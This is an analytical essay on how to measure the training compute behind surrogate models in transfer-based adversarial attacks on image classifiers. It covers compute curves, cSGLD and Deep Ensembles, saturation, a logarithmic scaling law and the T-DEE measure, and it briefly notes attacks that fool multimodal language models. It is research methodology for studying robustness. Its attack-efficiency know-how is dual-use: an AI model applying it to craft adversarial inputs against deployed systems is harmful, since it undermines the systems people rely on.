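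Training compute also varies among attacks that modify the surrogate. DRA, which fine-tunes the network first, has the highest average success rate in this category, at 86.4%. SGM, which changes only how gradients flow through an ordinary network, averages 46.5%. Five other attacks in the category use surrogates specially trained by their developers. Wang and colleagues don't report how much compute any of this training took, so readers can't tell how much of the 40-point gap between DRA and SGM an attacker could have closed by using the same compute on ordinary networks.

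Their comparison of ensemble attacks has the same weakness. It lists four networks as the surrogate and nine other systems as targets. Averaging the four networks' outputs has a mean success rate of 52.2% on those targets. AdaEA, which adjusts the weight of each network, reaches 52.6%. MBA, which samples models from a distribution obtained by fine-tuning, is the only attack with a clear lead, at 63.0%. Ghost Networks, which makes variants of one network by randomly disturbing its connections, does worst. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the variants. But Ghost Networks fools Inception-v3, one of the four listed surrogates, on only 51.6% of images, while most of the other attacks fool it on more than 95%. The most likely explanation is that Ghost Networks ran on ResNet-50 alone, and so used one trained network while the other attacks used four.

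### Drawing the curve

Once these conditions hold, the researcher runs the attack with the first model a training method produces and plots the success rate against the compute spent so far. Adding the second model and repeating the attack gives the second point. Gubri and colleagues drew their curves this way, with one point for each added model.

Each curve starts at the compute needed to obtain its first usable model, which on ImageNet is 45 epochs for SSE and 140 for SWAG. The space to the left should stay empty, because a line drawn up from zero would suggest that an attacker could stop SWAG at 70 epochs and get half of its benefit. Starting the curve at zero compute because the pretrained network already existed would leave out most of the compute that FGE and SWAG require.

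The shape of each curve depends on how the method produces its models. Each point on the Deep Ensemble curve is 130 epochs to the right of the previous one. The SWAG curve is almost vertical because each further model takes so little compute. VI has a single point because Gubri and colleagues treat its trained distribution as one surrogate. On ImageNet, the cSGLD curve has tight groups of three points, one group per cycle, with long gaps between groups.

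On CIFAR-10, moving from the first cSGLD cycle to the second took 46 to 50 epochs of training and raised success by about 5 points, from 76.58% to 81.56%. The remaining models of the second cycle took only four more epochs and raised it another 5.6 points, to 87.20%. A plot with one point per cycle would have shown a single rise of about ten points and hidden that roughly half of it took only four epochs. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from starting new cycles.

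A logarithmic horizontal axis is often useful because training can range from 45 to nearly 2,000 epochs. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios of compute, so if one method always needs half as much training as another, its curve is a constant distance to the left of the other's.

### Reading across and reading up

Compute curves show both comparisons from the first section. Readers can compare success at equal compute from the curves' heights at one point on the horizontal axis, and compute at equal success from how far right each curve reaches a given height.

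The MI-FGSM figures in the table above show both readings. At 225 epochs, cSGLD succeeds on 93.61% of images. A Deep Ensemble can't use exactly 225 epochs, because each network takes 130. One network leaves 95 epochs unused and reaches 63.70%, 29.9 points behind cSGLD. Two networks exceed the limit by 35 epochs and reach 79.27%, which cuts the gap to 14.3 points. Gubri and colleagues use the second comparison, which slightly favours the baseline. (Their text gives the gap as 13.8 points, but their detailed results give 14.3.) A straight line between the two points would imply that an attacker could train 1.7 networks, so a step is more accurate.

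The other way to read the plot is to fix the success rate and compare the compute needed to reach it. cSGLD reaches 93.61% with 225 epochs. A Deep Ensemble of two networks falls short of that rate and one of five exceeds it, so a Deep Ensemble needs between 260 and 650 epochs to match cSGLD. The points for three and four networks would narrow this range, and a later section gives an exact equivalent.

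Sometimes one method never reaches the other's success rate, so the plot doesn't show how much compute it would need to match it. With I-FGSM under the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, cSGLD reaches 92.38% after 300 epochs of training, while fifteen independent networks reach only 62.08% after a total of 4,500. The entry for the independent networks is then "more than 4,500 epochs". Extrapolating their curve would give a larger compute ratio, but no experiment supports it.

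When two curves cross, one method has the higher success rate below that amount of compute and the other has the higher rate above it. Crossings are common because where a curve starts, how fast it rises and how high it gets depend on different properties of the method. A method that needs a large fixed amount of compute starts further to the right. Its curve then rises quickly if each additional model takes little compute to train. How high the curve gets depends on how much the models differ from one another, and models that take little compute tend to be similar because they come from short stretches of the same training run. A paper that compares two methods at a single amount of compute can't show a crossing, and an author who chooses that amount after seeing the results can pick one where the new method wins.

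The gap between two curves also depends on the attack. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 surrogate and a cSGLD surrogate for 135 epochs each. Against another ResNet-50, plain I-FGSM with an L-infinity budget had success rates of 47.81% with the first surrogate and 78.71% with the second, a gap of almost 31 points. Adding momentum and Input Diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, raised the rates to 82.47% and 93.97% and narrowed the gap to 11.5 points. A claim about a surrogate's value should therefore name the attack and preferably include results for a strong one.

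### Six training methods on two datasets

Gubri and colleagues plotted the widest set of compute curves for surrogates, covering the six methods whose schedules the previous section described. They allowed each method roughly 900 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 260 on ImageNet, although VI and SWAG stop earlier.

On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, FGE's curve starts at a larger amount of compute than those of cSGLD and SSE, then rises above both and stays there. FGE collects all its models near one trained network, so this result means the neighbourhood of a single network contains enough variety to help an attack transfer.

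Gubri and colleagues place the overtaking point at 0.30 petaflops, which doesn't fit FGE's schedule. FGE needs 164 epochs to produce its first CIFAR-10 model, or 8.2 million passes over individual images. Dividing 0.30 petaflops by that number gives about 37 million operations per pass, but a 110-layer network like theirs needs well over 100 million just to classify one image. The order of the curves doesn't depend on this unit, but the 0.30 petaflops figure can't be reliably converted into epochs.

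On ImageNet the result reverses, and FGE is not competitive with cSGLD, SSE or a Deep Ensemble, which all collect models from several separate regions. Gubri and colleagues suggest that good sets of weights are less well connected on larger datasets, so short steps away from one network don't lead to useful new ones.

The learning rates allow a simpler explanation. FGE's learning rate peaked at 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.0001 on ImageNet, fifty times lower. With such small updates, the ImageNet models may hardly have moved from their starting network. SWAG also stays near one network, but it used a constant learning rate of 0.001 on ImageNet and did much better for the compute it used. Running FGE on ImageNet with a higher learning rate would help distinguish between the two explanations.

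SWAG is efficient on both datasets because its success rate keeps rising after the first model with almost no further training. An attacker with a trained network and little compute would therefore choose SWAG. On ImageNet, however, its final success rate is lower than that of cSGLD or SSE, so an attacker starting from scratch with 200 epochs available would choose cSGLD.

VI's ranking changes with the dataset and the norm. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, it has a lower success rate than a Deep Ensemble and uses more compute. It beats the Deep Ensemble on CIFAR-10 under L2 and on ImageNet.

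On ImageNet, the Deep Ensemble has only two points by 260 epochs, so none of the curves show how the methods compare when an attacker can train five or ten networks. In separate results, five networks beat cSGLD under most iterative attacks, which suggests that the order of the methods may change with more training compute.

### An equal-compute test with an unknown architecture

In the comparisons so far, the attacker knows the target's architecture. Gubri and colleagues removed that knowledge in ImageNet tests that held out one of five architectures, and they kept training compute and attack compute equal. One surrogate had a single ordinary network of each of the other four architectures. The other used the same 135 epochs per architecture to run three cSGLD cycles, which produced nine models per architecture. The first surrogate therefore contained 4 models and the second 36, but both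 attacks computed four gradients per iteration.

| Held-out target | cSGLD, L2 | Ordinary training, L2 | cSGLD, L-infinity | Ordinary training, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.28% | 72.99% | 92.21% | 69.65% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90.61% | 72.31% | 89.83% | 69.01% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.25% | 64.72% | 90.86% | 61.00% |
| MNASNet | 95.98% | 84.21% | 95.85% | 82.25% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 81.88% | 53.99% | 79.40% | 49.71% |

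cSGLD wins all ten comparisons, by between 11.8 and 29.9 points. The smallest gains are against MNASNet, where ordinary training already succeeds more than 80% of the time and leaves less room for improvement. Against ResNet-50 under L2, the share of images that the target still classifies correctly falls from 27% to less than 7%.

This is strong evidence that cSGLD makes better use of 135 epochs per architecture. The test covers only that amount of training, so it gives one point on each curve and can't show where the curves might cross.

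Even at 135 epochs, cSGLD did not always have the advantage in a related test. With surrogates of only one architecture, it had the higher success rate in 39 of 40 cases where the target's architecture differed. But when both surrogate and target were MNASNet, the ordinary network's success rate was higher by 2.2 points under L2 and 3.9 under L-infinity. Gubri and colleagues reused published cSGLD settings developed for ResNet-50, which may be less suitable for a small mobile network.

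### How certain a curve is

A success rate measured on a limited number of images has a sampling error, even if everything else is exact. For a rate $p$ measured on $N$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The six-method curves come from one attack run with 5,000 images. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 5000}$, or about 0.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.8 points either way. With the 1,000 images that Wang and colleagues use, the standard error is 0.95 points at a 90% success rate and 1.6 points at 50%.

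Comparing two surrogates on the same images allows a more precise test, because some images are easy to attack with any surrogate and others are hard. A paired test ignores the images where both surrogates succeed or both fail. It counts only the $b$ images that the first surrogate alone turns into successful attacks and the $c$ images where only the second succeeds. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, divides their difference by its expected random variation:

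$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Suppose attacks from two surrogates succeed on 91% and 90% of the same 5,000 images. Treating the two rates as independent gives a standard error of 0.59 points for the difference, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. But if the surrogates disagree on only 200 images, with 125 favouring the first and 75 the second, then $z$ is $50/\sqrt{200}$, or about 3.5, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. This test needs the outcomes for individual images, which researchers rarely publish but could release as a small file.

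The researcher can use the same records to put a band around a whole curve. They draw 5,000 images at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate every point on both curves. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between the curves at each amount of compute gives an interval. Each repetition must use the same images for both curves to keep the benefit of pairing.

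None of this covers randomness in the attack itself, such as the order in which it uses the models. The spread that Gubri and colleagues report over three attack runs is usually below one point. However, with EfficientNet-B0 surrogates and MNASNet as the target, under L-infinity, cSGLD reached 63.67% with a standard deviation of 3.16, against 60.14% for an ordinary network. With only three runs, this 3.5-point difference isn't statistically significant, although it counts as one of the 39 wins.

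The published curves also don't show how much results vary between training runs. For a Deep Ensemble, researchers can estimate this variation with little compute by changing which networks enter the ensemble. Fifteen trained networks can form 105 different pairs or 3,003 different groups of five. Attacking 5,000 images with one group takes 250,000 backward passes, so testing twenty groups takes 5 million, about 3% of the passes needed to train a single network.

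The estimate becomes unreliable as the groups approach the size of the pool. Two random groups of five out of fifteen share 1.7 networks on average, so their results are more alike than those of separately trained groups. There is only one possible group of fifteen, so the estimated spread would be zero however much results varied between separately trained groups of that size. Splitting the pool into three groups of five avoids the overlap but leaves only three measurements.

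Models from one cSGLD run need different treatment because they all depend on the same starting weights and sequence of training batches. Comparing different subsets of the fifteen models shows how much individual models matter, but finding out how much results vary between runs requires complete new runs. Three runs of 225 epochs take 675 epochs in total, slightly more than training five ordinary networks.

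Uncertainty in success rate also creates uncertainty in the compute needed to reach that rate, and this uncertainty is larger where the curve is flatter. In the MI-FGSM results, going from one network to two adds 15.6 points over 130 epochs, so a sampling error of 0.6 points shifts the matching compute by about 5 epochs. Going from five networks to fifteen adds only 3.9 points over 1,300 epochs, so an error of 0.3 points shifts it by about 100 epochs on average, most of the 130 needed to train another network. A claim that one method needs a certain fraction of another's compute should therefore include an interval in epochs, especially at high success rates.

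## When more models stop helping

Most compute curves rise steeply and then flatten, which is called saturation. A flat stretch may mean that the training method has reached its limit, but the cause can also be the attack, the target or the number of test images. If new models resemble the old ones, the attacker needs to train them differently. If the attack never uses the new models, more attack steps will fix the problem.

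The best documented case comes from the CIFAR-10 comparison by Gubri and colleagues, who attacked with I-FGSM under the L-infinity norm. Over the first two cSGLD cycles, as the previous section showed, success rose from 76.58% through 81.56% to 87.20%. Later the effect of each addition became noisy, at these points:

| Method | Gains become noisy beyond | Models at that point | Training compute at that point |
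|---|---|---|---|
| cSGLD | 6 cycles | 30 | 300 epochs |
| SWAG | 17 samples | 17 | about 306 epochs |
| SSE | 7 models | 7 | 280 epochs |
| FGE | 35 models | 35 | 300 epochs |

The last two columns follow from the training schedules. The number of models varies fivefold, but all four methods had used about 300 epochs. SWAG's total could hardly have been different, because its samples take almost no training. Gubri and colleagues don't comment on the agreement among the other three, which may be a coincidence.

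They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the models had become too strongly correlated. The success rate might instead have already been close to 100%, the attack might have had too few steps to use every model, the models' gradients might have cancelled out, or the remaining gains might have been smaller than the measurement noise.

### A success rate close to 100%

When a surrogate already fools the target on 98% of images, the next model can add at most two percentage points, however good it is. One way to test for this ceiling is to take the images that the target still classifies correctly and measure what share of them each doubling of the surrogate causes it to misclassify. If that share holds steady while the gain in percentage points shrinks, the 100% ceiling explains why the success rate flattens.

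Gubri and colleagues report results for 1, 2, 5 and 15 independent networks, which makes this test possible. The step from two networks to five is 1.32 doublings and the step from five to fifteen is 1.58, so the table gives the change per doubling for each step.

| Attack | Measure, per doubling | 1 to 2 networks | 2 to 5 | 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, I-FGSM, L-infinity | Points gained | 16.5 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
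| | Share of remaining images fooled | 39% | 62% | 59% |
| ImageNet, FGSM, L-infinity | Points gained | 9.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| | Share of remaining images fooled | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, I-FGSM, L2 | Points gained | 8.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| | Share of remaining images fooled | 16% | 11% | 5% |

On ImageNet, the I-FGSM curve looks almost flat after five networks because of a ceiling effect. Each doubling of the number of networks still removes more than half of the images that the attack had failed to fool. On CIFAR-10 under L2, both the gain in success rate and the share of remaining images removed shrink, and the curve stalls at 62%. This stall has a different cause, explained below.

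The ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because the perturbation budget may be too small to push some images across a class boundary. Attacking the target directly, using its weights, gives an estimate of the highest rate the budget allows. A higher rate from another surrogate can also show that there is room to improve. The cSGLD surrogate reached 92.74% on CIFAR-10 after six cycles, but fifteen independent networks reached 97.83% against the same target, so a ceiling was not what flattened the cSGLD curve.

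When success rates are near 100%, a harder test can reveal differences between surrogates. In *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that untargeted attacks soon reached 100% success, and rose steadily only when the perturbation budget was cut to 2/255. Targeted attacks leave more room for improvement, but querying the target model can also bring them close to 100%. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues ran targeted attacks with up to 50 queries per image. Ten surrogates fooled DenseNet-121 on 98 of 100 images, so using twenty could add only two. Against VGG-19, the same method with twenty surrogates succeeded on 96% of images after 50 queries, but on only 54% at the first query, before any feedback, so transfer alone still left plenty of room for improvement.

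### New models that resemble the old ones

Models that share peculiarities add less to an ensemble than independent ones. Statistics has a standard formula for this, based on the variance of an average. If $n$ quantities have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, 5 models count as 2.8 independent models and 50 models count as 4.6. However many models the attacker adds, the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 5.

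These numbers illustrate the mechanism and were not fitted to attack data. Nobody has shown that a single $\rho$ describes a real surrogate, and the formula doesn't give a success rate. But the formula shows why a surrogate can stop improving at a modest size, even if every new model is accurate and the attack uses all of them.

Starting a new training cycle can matter more than saving more models from the current one, as a slightly longer version of the calculation shows. Suppose models have a correlation of 0.9 within a cycle and 0.2 across cycles. Five cycles with one model each give an effective number of 2.8. Saving three models per cycle, for fifteen in total, raises it only to 2.9, while fifteen cycles with one model each would give 3.9. These correlations are invented too, but the pattern matches what Gubri and colleagues saw on ImageNet, where attack success improved mainly when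 cSGLD reached a new low-loss region. On CIFAR-10, the later models of the second cycle helped as much as entering that cycle, so models within a cycle were probably less alike there.

The most direct test is to replace the later models with the same number from a fresh training run. On CIFAR-10, for example, two separate cSGLD runs of three cycles take 300 epochs and give 30 models, the same as one run of six cycles. If the two runs together transfer better, correlation within a run was limiting the single run. Gubri and colleagues recommend multiple runs as a promising direction but don't report this comparison. They do report that five independent networks had a success rate of 94.81%, two points above the thirty cSGLD models. This suggests that thirty models from one run contain less variety than five separate ones, although it doesn't show which method is more efficient, because the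 five networks took five times as much training.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares surrogates that contain the same number of models. One of its baseline attacks, CSA, uses several checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from each surrogate network. The researchers kept the total at 28 checkpoints while increasing the number of networks from four to six and then eight, and average success against nine transformers and eight convolutional networks rose each time. The gain therefore came from which models the surrogate contained. Variety is the likely reason, though some of the added networks were also larger.

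Researchers can compare surrogates' gradients to look for redundancy before running a full attack. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks on object detectors, uses this measure to choose surrogates from a large pool. It starts with the two least similar detectors, then compares every remaining candidate with those already chosen and adds one at a time until the ensemble is large enough.

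High similarity alone doesn't prove that a model is redundant. Two networks can have similar gradients because they share a training run, or because both have a weakness common to most networks, which is what a transfer attack relies on. If pairs from one training run are much more similar than pairs of independently trained networks, the extra similarity is redundancy.

### More models than attack steps

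A curve can also end early because the attack uses at most one model per step. The SWAG curve stops at 50 samples only because the attack has 50 steps, though SWAG could have produced more models.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Gubri and colleagues ran cSGLD for 18 cycles of five models each, which produced 90 models. The attack used one model per step for 50 steps, so 40 models went unused. Because the attack takes models in random order, the 50 it uses include at least one from 17.7 of the 18 cycles on average. Nearly every region that cSGLD visited therefore still contributed to the attack, but with fewer models.

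The test for this cause is to rerun the attack with at least as many steps as there are models, giving every surrogate, including a single network, the same increase in steps. If only the large surrogates improve, unused models caused the plateau. If the single network also improves, the attack had not converged.

The CIFAR-10 gains became noisy when the four methods had between 7 and 35 models. Too few steps can't explain why the noise began there, because the attack's 50 steps were enough to use every model at least once. With 35 models, the attack used 15 of them twice and 20 once.

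### Gradients that cancel

Some ensemble attacks query every surrogate at each step and average the gradients. Liu and colleagues ran attacks on ensembles of 1 to 30 models and measured the average size of the gradient after ten steps. With MI-FGSM, it shrank towards zero as models were added, a problem they call gradient conflict. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point in largely random directions, so averaging cancels them out.

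A short calculation shows how far random directions can account for the shrinkage. Take $T$ gradients of equal length whose average pairwise cosine similarity is $c$. The length of their average, relative to the length of one gradient, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)c}{T}}$$

With 30 unrelated gradients, $c$ is 0 and the average is 18% as long as each gradient, even if no two gradients oppose each other. The expression under the root is one divided by the effective number from the previous formula, with $c$ in place of $\rho$. Measuring $c$ can therefore separate the two causes. High similarity between gradients suggests redundant models, while little or no similarity suggests cancellation.

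However, the size of the averaged gradient is weaker evidence than it seems. MI-FGSM rescales each gradient and then keeps only its signs, so a short gradient moves the pixels as far as a long one unless it is exactly zero. Cancellation harms the attack by changing the gradient's direction, because the few components that survive averaging may reflect little of what the models share. A small gradient can also mean that the attack has already fooled all the surrogates and has nothing left to improve.

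The test therefore needs to record the loss on the surrogates and the length of the average gradient relative to the individual ones at each step. If the average is much shorter while the attack is still failing on many surrogates, cancellation is likely. Changing the optimizer can confirm this. SVRE uses the variation among the models' gradients to correct their average, as Wang and colleagues describe. The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for perturbations where the models' gradients agree and the loss is flat. Liu and colleagues found that both methods kept the average gradient from vanishing. MI-FGSM also kept improving as they added models, but more slowly, so cancellation only reduced the gains in their experiments.

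Gubri and colleagues' single-architecture attacks use one model per iterative step, so gradients can't cancel within a step, though successive steps can still undo one another.

Gubri and colleagues' L2 attack on CIFAR-10 also plateaued, with fifteen independent networks reaching only 62.08%, mainly because individual networks' gradients had vanished before averaging, rather than because averaging cancelled them. They counted a gradient as vanished if its length was below $10^{-8}$, the numerical tolerance of their attack software. On the original test images, 59% of the individual gradients had vanished, compared with 64% of the averaged gradients. The networks had lost their gradients on largely the same images. If gradients had vanished independently across networks, all fifteen would have vanished on fewer than one image in a thousand.

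Adding another network trained in the same way does little for images whose gradients vanish. With cSGLD, only 3% of individual gradients vanished, and the success rate under L2 was 92.38%. The L-infinity attack uses only the gradient's signs, so even a tiny gradient is usable, and fifteen independent networks reached a 97.83% success rate with it. Checking individual gradients before averaging them shows whether they vanished or cancelled each other out.

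### Gains smaller than the noise

A curve can look flat or jagged while it is still rising slowly. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 87.20% to 92.74% between the second and sixth cSGLD cycles, or less than 0.3 points per model. This rate is approximate because the 92.74% figure comes from a separate experiment. With 5,000 images, the standard error near 93% is almost 0.4 points, so the effect of one more model was hard to see even before the point where Gubri and colleagues describe it as noisy.

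Using the same images at every point reduces the noise, as the previous section explained. Suppose an extra model raises success by $g$, and the old and new surrogates give different outcomes on a share $d$ of the images. Reaching two standard errors in the paired test takes about

$$N = \frac{4d}{g^2}$$

images. If the gain is 0.1 points and the outcomes differ on 2% of images, $N$ is 80,000, eight times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. A gain of one point with 4% disagreement needs only 1,600.

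Researchers should therefore test for saturation by adding several models at a time. Comparing 7 SSE models with 14 is far more informative than comparing 7 with 8. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with several attack seeds and report an interval for the gain. If the whole interval lies below the smallest gain that would matter, the curve is flat for practical purposes. If the interval is wide, researchers can't tell a plateau from a slow rise.

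Correlation and noise are therefore the most likely causes of the CIFAR-10 plateaus, and they probably act together. Correlation shrinks the gain from each added model until it is too small to detect in a single run on 5,000 images. The published results don't show whether the curves would rise further with more models.

### A scaling law for varied models

Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about adding models. They collected 64 public image classifiers and built ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, choosing the members at random. They took 100 images and tried to make each target classify them as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of an attack that combines CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies. The seven targets included Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. The success rate rose roughly in a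 straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates, $T$:

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is $C$ with one surrogate and, if the logarithm has base 2, changes by $\alpha$ each time the number of surrogates doubles. Liu and colleagues report that $\alpha$ depends on the target's architecture, while $C$ also changes with the attack settings and the label. Results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of models. Straight lines also fitted results against six defended targets, and against multimodal language models when the surrogates were image encoders.

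The 64 classifiers come from 26 families of networks, from AlexNet to recent transformers, so they should be less alike than thirty models saved from one training run. The correlated-sample formula then allows a much longer rise. With $\rho = 0.02$, for example, 64 models are equivalent to 28 independent ones, and the limit is 50 however many models are added. A steady rise up to 64 varied models is therefore compatible with an early plateau for models from a single run.

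The theoretical support for the law is much weaker than the experimental support. Liu and colleagues assume that the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution of classifiers. They prove that, as $T$ grows, the crafted example approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ and its excess loss shrinks at a rate of $1/T$. They acknowledge that their models don't strictly meet the assumption, because both surrogates and targets are public networks pretrained on ImageNet, and they describe the theorems as "not directly related with the empirical result".

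Two further problems support that caution. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at the best adversarial example, but it may not be if the search reaches the limit of the perturbation budget first. Also, for the usual classification loss, the theory predicts an excess loss of about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $T$ is the number of surrogates. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the excess would be about 1,176. The losses Liu and colleagues measured usually lie between 0 and 10, so 64 models are evidently far too few for the theorem's approximation to apply.

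The measurements are therefore the only support for the logarithmic law. Its average squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the label, or a typical error of 5 to 6 percentage points. With 100 images, sampling error alone is 5 points at a success rate of 50%. The line fits about as well as could be expected, but a gently bending curve would also fit about as well.

The line must bend somewhere, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and a logarithm has no upper limit. If one surrogate succeeds on 10% of images and 64 succeed on 70%, each doubling adds 10 points, and the line would reach 100% at 512 models. The independent networks in the earlier table show this bend. Under I-FGSM on ImageNet, the gain per doubling fell from 16.5 points to 3.5 as success approached 100%. Under FGSM, where success stayed below 77%, the gain fell only from 9.4 points to 7.0. Those attacks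 were untargeted and used one architecture, so they test the law's shape but not its values for varied classifiers.

When each doubling of the number of models adds the same gain, each additional model adds less than the one before. In the example with 10 points per doubling, the second model adds 10 points and the sixty-fourth adds 0.23. A straight line against $\log T$ rises far more slowly than exponential convergence, which is how Liu and colleagues describe it, because each equal gain takes twice as many additional models as the previous one.

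### The number of models is not compute

The horizontal axis of the scaling law is the number of models, but the models differ in how much computation they need. Two of the 64 are RegNets named for the number of operations they use to classify an image. RegNet-X-400MF uses about 400 million and RegNet-X-32GF about 32 billion, or 80 times as many. These figures are not training totals, but if both networks trained for the same number of epochs on the same images at the same size, their training compute would also differ by a factor of about 80. Training 64 separate copies of the smaller network would then take less compute than training one copy of the larger.

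Differences in training data widen the range further. Most of the 64 models were trained on the standard ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images, but BEiT and one of the vision transformers were first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million, so each pass through it covers about eleven times as many images.

Random selection reduces this problem because an ensemble of 32 then takes, on average, twice as much compute to train as an ensemble of 16, so the law can be read as describing average compute. But an attacker could instead add the small networks first. Plotting the same ensembles against their total training compute would show whether large networks improve the attack enough to justify their extra compute, but Liu and colleagues don't report those totals.

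Attack compute also rises with the number of surrogates. An attack that visits every surrogate at each of 40 steps makes 40 model visits per image with one surrogate and 2,560 with 64, and each visit can require several gradients. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, crafting one query on one graphics card took 2.4 seconds with 4 surrogates, 9.6 with 10 and 18 with 20. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, the number of inner loops was four times the number of surrogates, so larger ensembles also used more computation per image. Part of the gain credited to extra models in these experiments may come from the extra gradients.

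The number of surrogates also doesn't show how well an attack uses each one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes an attack on multimodal language models that reached 71.7% with three surrogates, while a competing method reached 69.7% with six. Increasing the number of altered views of each image from three to ten raised the first attack's result to 81.4% with the same three surrogates, but crafting each image then took about 245 seconds.

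## Converting success into an equivalent number of independent models

A surrogate's strength can be measured as the number of independently trained networks that would transfer equally well. This is more useful than counting the models in the surrogate, because thirty models from one training run can transfer less well than five from separate runs. If a surrogate transfers as well as four independently trained networks, a researcher can compare the compute it took with the compute needed to train four networks normally.

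### The Deep Ensemble Equivalent

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) introduced this unit for a different purpose, to study how good an ensemble's probability estimates are on unaltered images. Its main measure was the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct label.

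A log-likelihood is hard to interpret on its own, because what counts as a good value depends on the dataset, the architecture and the number of models. Ashukha and colleagues therefore converted each value into the size of the Deep Ensemble with the same performance, which they called the Deep Ensemble Equivalent (DEE):

$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\left\{\, l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \right\}$$

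Here $k$ is the number of models that method $m$ uses, and CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood. Calibrating an ensemble means adjusting its temperature, a single number that makes all its predictions more or less confident, to maximize the log-likelihood. Skipping this step can change how the methods rank. The size $l$ can be fractional because we interpolate linearly between the measured points. Repeating the search with the Deep Ensemble's score raised or lowered by one standard deviation gives a lower and an upper bound.

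The reference required training 128 networks for each of four architectures on each of two CIFAR datasets, and 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Compared with this reference, many elaborate methods that average dozens of models did no better than a few independent networks.

Ashukha and colleagues left training time out of the main part of the study because they expected faster training methods to make any such comparison obsolete, but they plotted training epochs against DEE in an appendix. On the CIFAR datasets, SSE, cSGLD and FGE needed on average two to five times fewer epochs than a Deep Ensemble to match its performance. However, they needed more models, and prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation.

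That drawback mostly disappears in an iterative attack that uses one model per step. Methods that produce many similar models with little training are therefore more attractive to an attacker than to someone who needs fast predictions.

### T-DEE and the compute ratio

Gubri and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with the transfer success rate and named the result the Transferability-Deep Ensemble Equivalent, or T-DEE. If $s_{\text{DE}}(n)$ is the success rate with $n$ independent networks and $s_m$ is the success rate of the method under assessment, then

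$$\text{T-DEE} = \min\left\{\, n \ge 1 : s_{\text{DE}}(n) \ge s_m \right\}$$

When $s_m$ lies between the success rates of two measured ensembles, with $n_a$ and $n_b$ networks, linear interpolation gives

$$\text{T-DEE} = n_a + (n_b - n_a)\,\frac{s_m - s_a}{s_b - s_a}$$

The compute ratio then brings in training compute:

$$R = \frac{\text{T-DEE} \times c}{C_m}$$

where $c$ is the compute needed to train one reference network and $C_m$ is the total for the method's surrogate. A ratio of 2 means that ordinary training would need twice as much compute to reach the same success rate. Adding models to a surrogate usually raises its T-DEE, but it raises the ratio only if T-DEE grows by a larger proportion than the compute does.

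The ratio also depends on how efficiently the reference networks train. If someone found a way to train equally good networks in half the epochs, every ratio would halve, even though the assessed methods had not changed. Ashukha and colleagues had this kind of obsolescence in mind.

T-DEE depends on more conditions than DEE does. An ensemble has one log-likelihood on a given test set, but its success rate, and therefore its T-DEE, varies with the target, the attack and the perturbation budget.

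### Why independent networks are the reference

When the surrogate and the target share an architecture, a Deep Ensemble samples from the distribution that the target came from, as the first section explained. Gubri makes this argument in his dissertation without claiming that ordinary training resembles Bayesian sampling, a claim the case for cSGLD relies on.

The argument holds only if the attacker repeats the target's training closely, down to the optimizer, and the attack finds the best perturbation for the surrogate. The attack can't find that perturbation if gradients vanish.

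Even if these conditions hold, a Deep Ensemble is guaranteed to be the best surrogate only when compute is unlimited. Training five independent networks may still be an inefficient use of 650 epochs, and the compute ratio measures how inefficient it is.

A very high equivalent number is also suspicious, because a method that far outperforms a large Deep Ensemble has probably benefited from the failure of one of these conditions. When about 70 SSE models reached a DEE of 100 with one architecture on CIFAR-10, Ashukha and colleagues similarly suggested that the reference networks might need longer training.

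On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Gubri and colleagues trained the reference networks in the same way as the targets. On ImageNet, the target was a ready-made PyTorch network. The reference networks came from Ashukha and colleagues, who used the default settings of PyTorch's example code but trained for 130 epochs, so the match is probably close but not exact. If the target's architecture is unknown, a Deep Ensemble still works as a unit of measurement, but there is no argument that it is the best surrogate in the limit.

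### A worked example

With I-FGSM under the L-infinity norm on ImageNet, cSGLD reached a success rate of 90.77%. Two independent networks reached 74.25% and five reached 92.81%. Interpolating between them gives

$$2 + 3 \times \frac{90.77 - 74.25}{92.81 - 74.25} = 4.67$$

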